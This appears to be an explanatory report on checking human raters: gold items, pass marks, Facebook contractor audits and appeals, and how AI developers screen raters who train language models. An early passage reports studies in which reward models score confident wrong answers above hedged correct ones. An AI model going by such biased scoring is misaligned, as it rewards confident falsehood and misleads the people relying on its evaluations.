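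A reward model can assign a high probability to one reply even when people disagree about which is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the majority's choices. In a dataset with four raters per pair of replies, the model gave the reply it favored an average probability of 0.786 when the raters agreed and 0.798 when they disagreed. The average was 0.820 when raters had strong preferences for opposite replies. In a second dataset, the average was slightly lower for disputed pairs (0.722) than for agreed ones (0.751). These are averages, and the items with the highest probabilities may be less disputed, but a high probability is by itself poor evidence that careful people agree.

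A model can also be certain because of a bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, three of them from a newer generation of the family that Liu, Cai and colleagues used. All five tended to score a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Some of the newer models, trained to stop favouring long replies, overcorrected and favoured short wrong answers over long correct ones.

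If a model both chooses the gold items and supplies their answers, its errors can enter the answer key. The key may rank a confident wrong reply above a hesitant right one, for example, and a careful rater will then be marked wrong. If the model is right on 95% of the items where its confidence is highest, a set of 50 such items will contain two or three wrong answers on average. These errors will probably reflect the same few biases, and raters who share those biases will score higher. Having experts check the candidate items would catch many of the errors, provided the experts answer before they see the model's choice.

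Choosing gold items by how certain their answers are also conflicts with the other requirement, that gold should resemble ordinary work. The items with the most certain answers are mostly the easiest, even if they have the same format as ordinary items, so a rater's score on them will overstate how well the rater handles the rest of the work.

### Does gold change how people work?

Liu, Cai and colleagues tested their method on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of replies to risky requests and chose the safer reply in each. Two of the nine pairs were gold, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 raters, the gold items looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two items with an added instruction to pick a particular reply to get the bonus.

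In the group with ordinary-looking gold, raters who passed both checks got 92.2% of the other seven items right, and those who failed at least one got 81.1% right. In the group with instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that ordinary-looking gold influences people's behavior more strongly.

The experiment doesn't show whether checks changed how people worked, because everybody had gold items and could earn the bonus, leaving no group without checks for comparison. The results do show that gold items can sort raters, since people who do well on two items tend to do well on seven others. Even the advantage in sorting is uncertain, because the two gaps differ by 4.1 percentage points, which is less than a third of one item per rater and could easily be luck with groups this small. One of the instructed checks also told raters to choose the more harmful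 reply, so a conscientious person who followed the main instruction to pick the safer one would have failed it.

For the seven ordinary items, the researchers kept only pairs on which another reward model gave the recorded answer a probability above 0.9. That makes "accuracy" easier to measure, but the experiment therefore doesn't test how gold performs when the rest of the work is hard.

Hettiachchi and colleagues did include a group without gold feedback. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to draw boxes around every face in a photograph, using 140 photographs with one to 14 faces each. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, and gave zero for a missed face. The group without gold feedback had an average score of 73.7%.

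Other workers had visible gold, meaning that the platform told them which items were checks, but only after they had submitted their boxes, so they couldn't take extra care over the checks alone. It then showed them their own boxes beside the correct ones, with a score for each face. Workers averaged 75.5% when they had one such item for every four ordinary ones and a warning that they could lose future tasks for poor work. Replacing the warning with a bonus for good scores made no detectable difference. Some other common remedies lowered accuracy. For example, workers paid in proportion to the number of faces averaged 69.1%.

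The researchers also varied when the gold items appeared. Workers who saw them all at the start got worse as they went on, while those checked throughout held steady. A mixed schedule, which checked workers often at first and then on one task in 20, worked about as well as constant checking and used 11 gold items per hundred tasks instead of 20.

The best version added a banner with the worker's running score, bonuses for reaching higher tiers and an extra check after each failure. Accuracy rose to 79.3%, mostly because workers did better on the crowded photographs, and they took slightly less time per photograph than workers who had no gold questions.

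This is better evidence that gold with feedback can improve people's work, although some of the gain may still come from losing careless workers. The best version of the system blocked workers who failed three checks in a row and had a low enough average. The simpler versions blocked nobody, but many workers left after a few photographs, and careless workers may have been more likely to leave. The task also suits visible gold unusually well, since there's little room for opinion about where a face is, and the researchers had left out photographs with ambiguous faces, such as those of statues.

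Showing raters the answer to a gold item also makes the item harder to reuse. If the pool of gold items is small, raters may come to recognise them, and their scores on these items are then a less reliable guide to the rest of their work.

### The pass mark

Suppose an employer uses ten gold items and a pass mark of eight. A rater who would match the key on 90% of such items in the long run will still fail about 7% of the time, through bad luck. A rater with a long-run rate of 70% will pass about 38% of the time. More items reduce both errors, even if the pass mark stays at 80%:

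| Gold items | Needed to pass | A 90% rater fails | A 70% rater passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 16 | 4% | 24% |
| 50 | 40 | 1% | 8% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.1% | 2% |

The share of good raters among those removed depends on who applied. If four-fifths of the raters match the gold answers 90% of the time and the rest match 70% of the time, nearly a third of those who fail a ten-item test will be from the better group.

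Repeating a short test makes an accurate rater more likely to fail by chance. A rater who is right 90% of the time has about a 30% chance of failing at least one of five ten-item tests. If the employer waited and judged all 50 answers together, the chance of failing would be 1%. But waiting also keeps careless raters on longer, and they produce more bad labels that the employer may have to throw away.

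### How many gold items are enough

Each gold item that a rater answers takes the place of an ordinary task. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for estimates of quantities such as prices. In their simplest model, each rater has a fixed bias, such as always guessing 10% too low, plus some random error. The employer measures the bias on the gold items, subtracts it from the rater's other answers and averages across raters. The average squared error of the result is

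(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the variance of a rater's random error, r is the number of raters per ordinary item and k is the number of gold items per rater. Raising k makes the second factor smaller, but it also leaves fewer answers for ordinary items, so r falls.

The best number of gold items per rater is roughly the square root of the number of items that each rater answers. For a rater who answers 100 items, the formula gives nine. Using four or 20 instead increases the error by only about 7%, but using one or 50 increases it by about two-thirds. If raters also differ in how erratic they are, the employer has more to learn about each of them, and the best number rises to about 15.

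The employer needs fewer gold items if it estimates every rater's bias and all the unknown answers together, because the ordinary items then also provide information about the raters. The best number of gold items per rater, k, is then about the number of items per rater divided by the square root of the number of ordinary items in the job. With 100 items per rater and 2,500 ordinary items, k is two. But this method depends on the model being right. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated raters with biases and then analysed the data as if the raters had none, the method needed gold for almost half of each rater's items.

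They also tested the rules on real guesses. The square-root rule did well on 386 people's forecasts of American football scores. It recommended too little gold when 155 students estimated the prices of household goods, though this did little harm. The students all tended to guess too low. Gold items with known prices made it possible to detect and correct this shared error, which would not have shown up in comparisons between students or averaged out with more of them.

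This correction copies any bias in the key. If the key's prices are 10% too low, the corrected estimates will be 10% too low. The square-root rule applies to numerical estimates, not to yes-or-no labels or decisions about whom to dismiss, and it assumes that the checks don't change how people work.

### Raters who adjust their effort

The theoretical part of the paper by Liu, Cai and colleagues drops that last assumption. A company announces a base wage, a bonus and a test based on n gold items. The rater then chooses a level of commitment, which the company can't see. In one version of the model, commitment is the share of items the rater reads carefully, and the rater labels the rest by coin flip. The company estimates commitment from the gold items and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

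The benchmark is a company that can observe commitment directly and set it in the contract. A company that has to rely on gold does worse, and Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that with a well-designed contract the shortfall shrinks at a rate of order

1 / √(n log n)

They also show that no such contract can guarantee a faster rate. If the shortfall followed this formula exactly, it would be about 4.5 times smaller with 100 gold items than with ten.

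That is slow compared with an ordinary statistical test. If raters never changed their effort, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with the number of items, much as in the table above. It falls more slowly here because raters can safely put in less effort when the test is more reliable.

Raters need to face some real risk of failing the test if it is to keep them working hard. Suppose a rater matches 90% of gold items by reading 80% of them carefully and guessing the rest. If the rater reads only 72% carefully, the match rate falls to 86%. With ten items and a pass mark of eight, this lowers the chance of passing by about eight points. With 100 items and a pass mark of 80, it lowers it by less than four points, because the rater was almost sure to pass anyway. The company can raise the pass mark to 88, but then a rater who keeps matching 90% will fail about one time in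 five.

In the model, raters dislike gambling with their pay, so the company has to pay them extra to accept that risk. If they didn't mind it, the company could use a single gold item with a large enough bonus. Real raters who need the money for rent presumably dislike the risk too.

In the model, carelessness is the only thing that can go wrong. A rater who reads every item closely and then guesses the auditor's answer would count as fully committed and collect the bonus.

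### Finding a faulty item and withdrawing it

Raters' answers are often the quickest way to find a mistake in the answer key. Appen shows the job's owner how many raters missed each gold item and how many contested it. In one example from Appen's *How to: Monitoring Test Questions*, every rater called a tweet negative, but the key listed it as neutral. The tweet was plainly negative, so the owner should change the key. In another, the key was out of date because a tweet had gained likes since the owner counted them. If too many raters miss and contest the gold items, Appen automatically pauses the job until the owner has reviewed them.

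A high miss rate can also mean that the key is right and the instructions are confusing, in which case Appen advises rewriting them. But if raters who do well on the other gold items miss this one more often than weak raters do, the key is probably wrong.

A few answers are enough to reveal a faulty easy item. If raters are right 90% of the time on a two-answer question, at least four of the first five will be marked wrong 92% of the time when the item is faulty, but only about once in 2,000 times when it is sound. If raters are right only 60% of the time, it takes about 65 answers to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error each way. The owner therefore takes longest to find mistakes in hard items, where they are also most likely.

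Miss rates don't reveal a faulty gold item when raters share the key-writer's error or have learned to repeat it, because few of them miss the item. Dismissals can also hide a fault. If raters who disagree with several faulty items are dismissed, the miss rate among those who remain goes down. Raters can't contest a honeypot, because they don't know they have failed it. To catch these errors, an employer can give some gold items, including ones that raters rarely miss, to someone who didn't help write the key and hasn't seen its answers.

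## Reviewer audits and appeals in content moderation

A rater who fails an open gold item can see the expected answer and contest it, but when the check is a colleague's second opinion, the rater has to persuade the colleague. The best documented system of review by colleagues operated in Phoenix, Arizona, where about 1,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram posts for Cognizant, an outsourcing company. *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (Newton, 2019), published in The Verge, describes the system based on interviews with a dozen current and former employees, nearly all identified by pseudonyms.

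### How Facebook checked its contractors

Moderators in Phoenix earned $15 an hour. One of them, whom Newton calls Miguel, judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. Each week, Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 decisions. A Cognizant auditor, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, judged those posts again. Facebook's own employees then audited some of the auditor's decisions, and an accuracy score was calculated from both rounds.

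Facebook told its contractors to put accuracy above everything else, and defined accuracy as how often its own employees agreed with the contractors' decisions in an audit. Cognizant had never met the 95% target for long, and its score was around 92% when Newton wrote. Each moderator started with 100 points, and anyone who fell below 95 risked losing their job.

Miguel, a moderator at Cognizant, thought the accuracy score was fake because "accuracy is only judged by agreement," as he told Newton. He said that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant counted as correct. Facebook's second round of audits could catch such a mistake only if its employees happened to check that post.

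Suppose an auditor disagrees with eight of a moderator's 100 decisions. If every post has one right answer, each disagreement contains at least one mistake, though it may be the auditor's. The 92 agreements could contain any number of mistakes. If the auditor and moderator are equally good at yes-or-no decisions and err independently, 92% agreement means that each is right about 96% of the time, so the score understates the moderator's accuracy. If both learned the same misreading of a rule, the score overstates it.

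### The right removal for the wrong reason

For each post he removed, Miguel also had to choose which rule it broke. If he correctly removed a post but chose a reason the auditor considered wrong, he still lost the point.

The reason a moderator records for removing a post matters even when the post would come down either way. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a trade body, lists "wrong selection" as a type of error because it leads to inconsistency and confusion about how a platform treats different content. The answers moderators record can also become training data. Facebook told the Oversight Board, the semi-independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, that moderators' answers to a series of guiding questions help its automated systems learn to recognise violations. A video of a murder recorded as hate speech could therefore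 mislead a classifier even though the moderator was right to remove it.

A single score that combines the removal decision with the choice of reason is hard to interpret. If a moderator and an auditor agree 97% of the time on whether to remove a post, half of the posts come down, and the two choose the same reason for 90% of the removals they agree on, the moderator scores about 92%. A second moderator who wrongly leaves up 5% of all posts, but always chooses the expected reason, scores 95% with a perfect auditor. Only the second moderator meets the target, although the first makes better decisions about what users see.

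### What one week's score could show

The 92% was a score for the whole site. If an individual moderator matched the auditors at that rate in the long run, the standard error of a weekly score based on 55 audited decisions would be

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 55) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

About 95% of weekly scores should fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, here between roughly 85% and 99%. One week's score is therefore not enough to distinguish a moderator who matches 92% of the time from one who matches 95%.

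With 55 decisions audited a week, a moderator could make only two errors and still reach the 95% target, because three errors gave a score of 94.5%. A moderator whose true accuracy was 92% would still reach the target in about one week out of six, while one whose true accuracy was exactly 95% would miss it slightly more than half the time. Even at 98%, a moderator would miss it in about five weeks a year. Distinguishing 92% from 95% with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 720 audited decisions, or 13 weeks of audits.

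Luck affected the site's score much less. If auditors checked 55 decisions from each of 1,000 moderators, and Facebook rechecked only a tenth of those, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points. Facebook could be fairly sure that Phoenix was missing its target, but Cognizant couldn't tell from one week's scores which moderators were responsible.

Some other sites had a stricter target. Cognizant's moderators in Tampa, Florida, had to reach 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019), and many apparently couldn't. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report from New York University's Stern business school, describes 98% as Facebook's general goal. Two former moderators in Dublin told Barrett that they lost their jobs because their scores slipped to the mid-90s. With a sample of 55, a 98% target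 allows only one error, and a moderator whose true rate is 98% would miss the target about 30% of the time.

### Getting the point back

A Phoenix moderator who lost a point could ask the auditor to reverse the decision, which employees called "getting the point back". Each audited decision was worth almost two percentage points, so one successful appeal could raise a moderator's score from 94.5%, below the target, to 96.4%, above it.

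Cognizant later made appeals harder by requiring moderators to convince a "subject matter expert" before an appeal could reach the auditor. These experts were contractors who were supposed to know the policies better and earned a dollar an hour more than moderators. Moderators who had lost too many points could ask Facebook for a final decision, but Newton heard that Cognizant sometimes fired them before Facebook had worked through its backlog.

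Christopher Gray, one of the two moderators dismissed in Dublin, told Barrett about an appeal he lost. He had removed a picture of a baby with its eyes closed and an adult's foot on its chest because he thought it showed a violent death. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead, and after a long argument the picture went back up.

Other appeals often succeeded. Clifford Jeudy, a former moderator in Tampa, estimated that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned, a rate that would raise a moderator with nine errors in 100 audited decisions from 91% to 97%. Jeudy concluded that the scores were never accurate. His figure is one person's recollection. The auditors may have made many mistakes and corrected them when someone pointed them out, or they may have given in to people who argued. In either case, two equally good moderators could get different scores because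 one of them appealed more.

Appeals also correct errors in only one direction, because moderators have an incentive to dispute a lost point but none to report a point they didn't deserve. If Miguel and his auditor both allowed a heroin sale, neither would appeal. A good appeals process can therefore remove many of the auditor's mistakes from the moderators' scores without finding any errors that auditors and moderators share.

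Cognizant banned moderators from lobbying auditors in person, but two former auditors told Newton that it happened regularly. One, whom Newton calls Randy, said that moderators tried to intimidate him five or six times in a year. Some waited by his car and threatened to beat him up over a ruling on nudity, and he began bringing a concealed gun to work. A former moderator in Tampa, who was suing Facebook and Cognizant, told Barrett that disputes over audits there occasionally ended in fist fights.

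A frightened auditor has a reason to return points regardless of the policy. The rater is then changing the auditor's answer rather than guessing it, which the earlier calculations didn't allow for. Newton doesn't report that Randy ever changed a ruling because of a threat.

### Rules from the team leader

Phoenix moderators had several sources of guidance, which sometimes conflicted. Facebook had public rules, longer internal guidelines and a 15,000-word set of further explanations, which it eventually merged into the guidelines. It also sent updates almost daily, often through Workplace, an internal version of Facebook whose feed showed posts out of order. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their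 feed.

Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from asking Facebook about gaps in its standards, apparently for fear of annoying the client. Cognizant filled some of the gaps itself. Facebook's standards didn't explicitly prohibit images of erotic asphyxiation, so a team leader declared that pictures of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin, according to three former moderators.

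A local rule like this can raise agreement at the site without bringing its decisions closer to Facebook's policy. If moderators and auditors in one building both apply the choking rule, the first audit will find no errors, but an auditor elsewhere might disagree with every decision based on it. Facebook's own employees were the most likely to notice the rule, because they didn't take instructions from the team leader. TSPA warns of a similar problem when one office misses a training update and a group of moderators all make the same mistake.

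Moderators in Dublin had lost a similar outside check. Valera Zaicev moderated posts from the former Soviet republics for a contractor called CPL. Zaicev spent the first year in Facebook's building, where Facebook's specialists could answer questions. After CPL moved Zaicev to another site, the daily target rose from 60 to 80 posts to 350, and arguments with auditors became daily. Zaicev told Barrett that CPL's supervisors didn't know the region's slurs, political tensions or terrorist groups.

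### Conforming, conflict and confusion

The moderators had a clear incentive to conform, but there is little direct evidence that they did. None of the moderators Newton quotes describes entering an answer they believed was wrong because they expected the auditor to prefer it.

Miguel comes closest to conforming. He left up the sentence "Autistic people should be sterilized", although it seemed offensive to him, because Facebook's policy at the time protected race and gender but not autism. But he wasn't conforming, because he believed the policy required this and his job was to apply it.

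The conflicting updates are evidence of confusion. The threats and fist fights are some evidence that people weren't conforming, since they would have had nothing to fight about if they had entered the answer the auditor wanted. Gray reported what he thought he saw in the picture of the baby and lost a point for it.

The choking rule is harder to classify. A moderator who thought Facebook would want the pictures removed, but left them up because the local auditor would, was conforming, while one who accepted the team leader's reading was only following instructions. We can't tell from Newton's account which was more common.

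Moderators also tried to agree among themselves on how to treat graphic images after events such as mass shootings, and sometimes settled on the wrong answer until managers corrected them. Some may have gone along with the group while privately disagreeing, but people also ask colleagues when they are unsure.

Conforming would be hard to find by interviewing people about disputes, because it prevents disputes. After Gray lost the argument, he knew how the auditor would judge the next picture of a motionless baby. He could remove it and probably lose another point, or leave it up against his own judgement. An employer could study this by asking moderators privately, with nothing at stake, how they would have decided posts like those on which they had recently lost an appeal. If their recorded decisions differed from their private answers, and always in the auditor's direction, that would be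 good evidence of conforming.

The interviews may also give too bleak a picture. A Facebook spokeswoman told Newton that the stories didn't reflect most contractors' daily experience. Five workers who volunteered to speak during Newton's visit said they felt safe and supported, although their boss was sitting beside them.

### Why Meta audits its reviewers

Silver wrote in *Hard Questions*, a 2018 Facebook blog post, that two people reviewing the same post should in theory always make the same decision, because the company wanted to keep personal views and biases out of moderation. Facebook ran weekly audits to find wrong decisions, and it also audited the auditors.

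In Phoenix, some moderators came to believe the conspiracy theories they were reviewing, and began to doubt that the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, had happened as reported. A moderator who thinks a massacre was staged may see nothing wrong with a post that says so, and an audit against a common policy can catch the resulting mistakes. The audit is less likely to catch them if the auditor has similar beliefs, and one auditor in Phoenix was trying to convince colleagues that the Earth is flat. Audits can also catch inattention. Barrett cites a Bloomberg report that many moderators at a site in Austin, Texas, streamed films or listened to music and paid as little attention to the work as possible.

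Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* (2024) gives a second purpose for audits, finding gaps in the policy. The two purposes can conflict. A cluster of disagreements about choking might alert Meta to a missing rule, but if somebody loses a point for every disagreement, moderators and auditors will try to settle on an answer before Meta sees the pattern. Meta says it has since given reviewers a tool for sending feedback on its policies, which lets them report a gap without losing points.

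In 2019 Facebook let a group of outside experts examine its methods. According to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019), they found the accuracy audits well designed, "if executed as described". The condition matters because the experts reviewed descriptions of the process and didn't audit the underlying data, so they couldn't have known whether a site was blocking questions or making up rules.

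The experts recommended that Facebook publish its accuracy rates, and that it compare moderators' decisions with users' understanding of the rules as well as with its internal "correct" one. The company replied in Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019). It rejected the comparison with users, who often didn't know or understand the rules and sometimes reported posts in organised campaigns. On accuracy rates, it answered that reasonable people disagree about some posts, which makes it difficult to define whether a moderator labelled them accurately. Only three months earlier, Newton had reported that moderators could lose their jobs for scoring below 95% on a mixture of posts that included such cases. (Whether agreement with a policy is the right goal for them is a separate question.)

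### Moderation audits in 2025 and 2026

Cognizant announced in October 2019 that it would leave content moderation, but auditing a sample of decisions is still common. TSPA's guide also describes "reverse quality sampling", in which a platform sends already reviewed posts through the normal queue again, much like honeypots. The copies have to look identical to new posts, which is difficult when a moderator would normally check the user's history or when the original case involved an emergency that is now over.

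Meta also publishes an estimate of how often it removes or restricts posts correctly. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people re-examine a sample of these posts and decide whether each one broke the rules. Two people may label the same post, with a third to break a tie. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right more than 99% of the time. But if the first two make the same mistake, the third never sees the post, so this procedure, too, misses shared errors.

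Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put this precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one in 11 or 12 of these actions was a mistake. These figures leave out posts that Meta allowed, such as a heroin advertisement that stays up, so they aren't comparable with Cognizant's 92%.

Violations that stay up count towards prevalence, Meta's estimate of how often people see posts that break its rules. The estimate also depends on the people who label the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram had appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the increase to better reviewer training and changes to the review process, which had affected how people labelled the samples. The report also said that AI would help measure prevalence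 in future.

AI is also taking over moderation itself. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside vendors over the next few years while keeping people in charge of the most serious decisions. By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The company was aiming for more than 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

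According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares such a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. Meta deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current methods, and continues to check it afterwards. The most experienced reviewers should set a better standard than a colleague who earns a dollar more, but the comparison still measures agreement, and an AI system could lose points for spotting violations that the reviewers miss. If the AI that measures prevalence and the AI that removes posts miss the same violations, the published figures won't include them. People could find some of these violations by labelling a random sample of posts without seeing either system's decision.

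In November 2026, Meta said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes the statement from The Guardian in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. In it, Meta doesn't say who decided what counted as a mistake. Meta employees told The Guardian that the AI often missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get wrong removals reversed. Both accounts could be accurate, because Meta was describing an average, and a system that makes fewer mistakes overall can still make more on difficult posts.

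The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announced research in October meant to produce guidance for companies adopting LLMs for content moderation.

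## How AI developers select and audit the raters who train language models

Someone at a platform can in principle tell a content moderator what a rule means, but raters who train language models often have to choose between two replies that both follow the rules. There is usually no independent answer to look up, so developers have used their own researchers' choices as the answer key.

Researchers' opinions influence the labels because researchers write the guidelines, decide who passes the entry test and supply the answers to gold items. They or their contractors also brief the reviewers and decide who stays on the project. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this influence when they wrote that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was aligned to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Chalkidis (2025) quotes the passage in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what AI companies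 disclose about this kind of training.

### What counts as a good reply

Which reply a rater should prefer depends on the instructions. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A thorough reply with one invented detail could therefore win a comparison in the training data and lose the same comparison in the final evaluations. The researchers also rewrote the instructions during the project as they worked out what they wanted to measure.

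Meta's priority differed from OpenAI's. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of openly released models, the people who wrote example answers had to put harmlessness above helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic reply. A rater who had done well at OpenAI would have had to change a habit to do well at Meta, even though the habit was correct under OpenAI's instructions.

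Some criteria leave more room for the reviewer's taste than others. A guide for contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies, which Cox obtained in 2026, asks for accurate assistance in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". A reviewer can check whether a reply is accurate but has to rely on their own sense of how warm it should be. Before rating anything, the contractors summarise what they think the user wants, which should help a reviewer tell whether a surprising score comes from misreading the request or from a different opinion of the reply.

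### Agreement with the researchers as a hiring test

OpenAI's early experiments gave its researchers a reason to care how often raters agreed with them and with one another. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters from Scale AI picked the best of four passages, so random picks would match 25% of the time. When they judged continuations meant to have positive sentiment, a rater and a researcher agreed 44% of the time, and two raters agreed 38% of the time. For summaries of Reddit posts, raters agreed with one another 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38%. Raters may have shared an idea of a good summary that the researchers didn't hold, but the margins of error are wide enough that the difference could be due to chance.

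Scale made its own gold items for this work from examples on which several trusted raters agreed. It varied each rater's mix of real tasks and checks, partly based on its confidence in that rater. The answer key therefore came from other raters, and the researchers used their own judgment only when they compared their choices with the results.

The researchers worked much more closely with the raters on the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained a model to write summaries that people preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the 2020 project's hands-on approach as an attempt to reduce disagreement between researchers and raters.

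According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few raters, then wrote instructions for the rest. New raters did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept raters who met a minimum standard for speed and "agreement with us", and fired the lowest performers as the project went on. Raters earned an hourly wage however many comparisons they finished, and could raise difficult cases in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls.

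The researchers also relied on their own opinion after collecting the labels. Raters recorded their confidence in each choice on a nine-point scale. For each rater, the researchers worked out the confidence level above which they could expect to agree with that rater 80% of the time. To choose between reward models, they tested them only on labels above that level.

### How often the researchers agreed with one another

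The summaries project also measured how often researchers agreed with one another. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Each choice was between two summaries, so random choices would have agreed half the time.

A score of 77% therefore understates the raters' accuracy. If one summary in each pair is better, and the researchers are equally accurate and err independently, 73% agreement between researchers means that each picks the better summary about 84% of the time. A perfect rater would then match a researcher only about 84% of the time, and a rater who matched 77% of the time would be picking the better summary about 90% of the time. These estimates suggest that the raters were more accurate than the researchers, but the margins of error are wide enough that both groups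 could have been equally accurate, at about 87%.

Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have revealed mistakes, or some researchers may have given way to others. Either way, an answer key written after discussion will look much more certain than the researchers were when they first read the summaries.

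Using more raters also improved agreement with the researchers. Where enough raters had judged the same pair, the majority of three agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. If the raters' errors had been independent, agreement would have risen to about 78%, so much of the disagreement was probably random. This calculation can't detect any taste the raters shared with the researchers, because it would count as part of the "right" answer.

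The researchers also found that leaving out labels from the raters who agreed with them least did not make the reward model more accurate. Other attempts to filter the data generally made it less accurate. The researchers had already turned away people who failed the training and fired the weakest of the rest, so these results don't show that selecting raters was pointless.

### The entry tests for InstructGPT and Llama 2

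For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 raters through the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI. It screened them mainly for how well they handled sensitive text, such as violent, sexual or political prompts and replies. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked replies by quality, and the researchers compared their answers with their own, using a "soft" cutoff of 75% agreement on each task. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and needed an average mark of about six out of seven from the researchers.

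Seventy-five percent is slightly higher than the rate at which the researchers on the summaries project agreed with one another. The tasks were different, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI's researchers would have failed the test. But a cutoff of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second researcher would have done on the same test.

The final criterion worked against choosing people who all thought alike. OpenAI asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech. It wanted a team that could recognise offence in many areas, but it couldn't legally hire by demographic group. It then made the final selection subjectively, without seeing the candidates' names.

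The raters OpenAI selected with its screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who hadn't taken the test and whose labels OpenAI used only for evaluation, agreed 77.3% of the time. So the test did not produce an unusually uniform group, but it may still have worked, since its aim was to find people who agreed with the researchers and noticed sensitive content.

Meta needed far more labels for Llama 2, about 1.4 million comparisons, and gave candidate raters four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second had 42 questions, including some on sensitive topics and some on ranking answers, and candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of them. In the third, they graded and ranked answers in 31 questions that Meta's team had already answered, and had to agree with the team on more than 26. In the fourth, they wrote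 replies to at least six prompts, and Meta marked the replies by hand.

To pass, a candidate had to agree with Meta's team on at least 27 of 31 questions, or 87%. A candidate who would normally agree with the team 90% of the time had about a one in five chance of failing through bad luck, while one who would agree 80% of the time had a 23% chance of passing. A candidate who would agree 73% of the time, the agreement rate for the researchers on the summaries project, had only about a 5% chance of passing. Meta's questions may have been easier, but the company did not report how often its team members agreed with one another.

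A more recent academic example shows how strict such a test can be. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared people and language models at marking errors in text. Candidates qualified if their marks matched the researchers' in-house marks with an F1 score above 0.5. F1 combines the share of a candidate's marks that match the in-house marks with the share of the in-house marks that the candidate found, and a perfect match scores 1. About 50 of 230 candidates qualified. The threshold was higher than the in-house annotators' agreement with one another, which averaged only 0.444 when seven of them marked the same 12 texts, though the qualifying texts may have been clearer than those 12.

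An entry test can make labels resemble the researchers' opinions without any rater conforming, by admitting people who already agree with them. It can also admit people who disagree but have read the guidelines closely enough to predict the answer key. Both groups get the same score. If the developer openly wants its own preferences in the model, either group is suitable, at least until raters reach cases that the guidelines don't cover.

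### Alternatives to matching a researcher

Selecting raters by agreement became common, though not universal. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training on human feedback, lists agreement with experts and agreement among raters as the two standard screening criteria. But Anthropic, according to Chalkidis, said it did not filter raters by agreement "or other direct measures of label quality" in its 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants. It chose the most prolific workers and mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping for diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd.

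Choosing prolific workers without checking their answers against a researcher's removes the reward for guessing the researcher's opinion, but it also removes the protection that the check provides. It favours people who work quickly or for long hours, and some of them may be fast because they don't read. Anthropic did discard comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference, which would have removed some close calls but not careless answers given with confidence.

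For OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often gave detailed feedback on the first rater's work, and the first could respond. This kind of exchange lets raters explain an unusual answer before it counts against them, but it takes time, and a rater who expects an argument may still prefer the answer least likely to start one. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI generally gave 5% of tasks to ten raters each and measured how often their rankings agreed.

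### What developers disclose now

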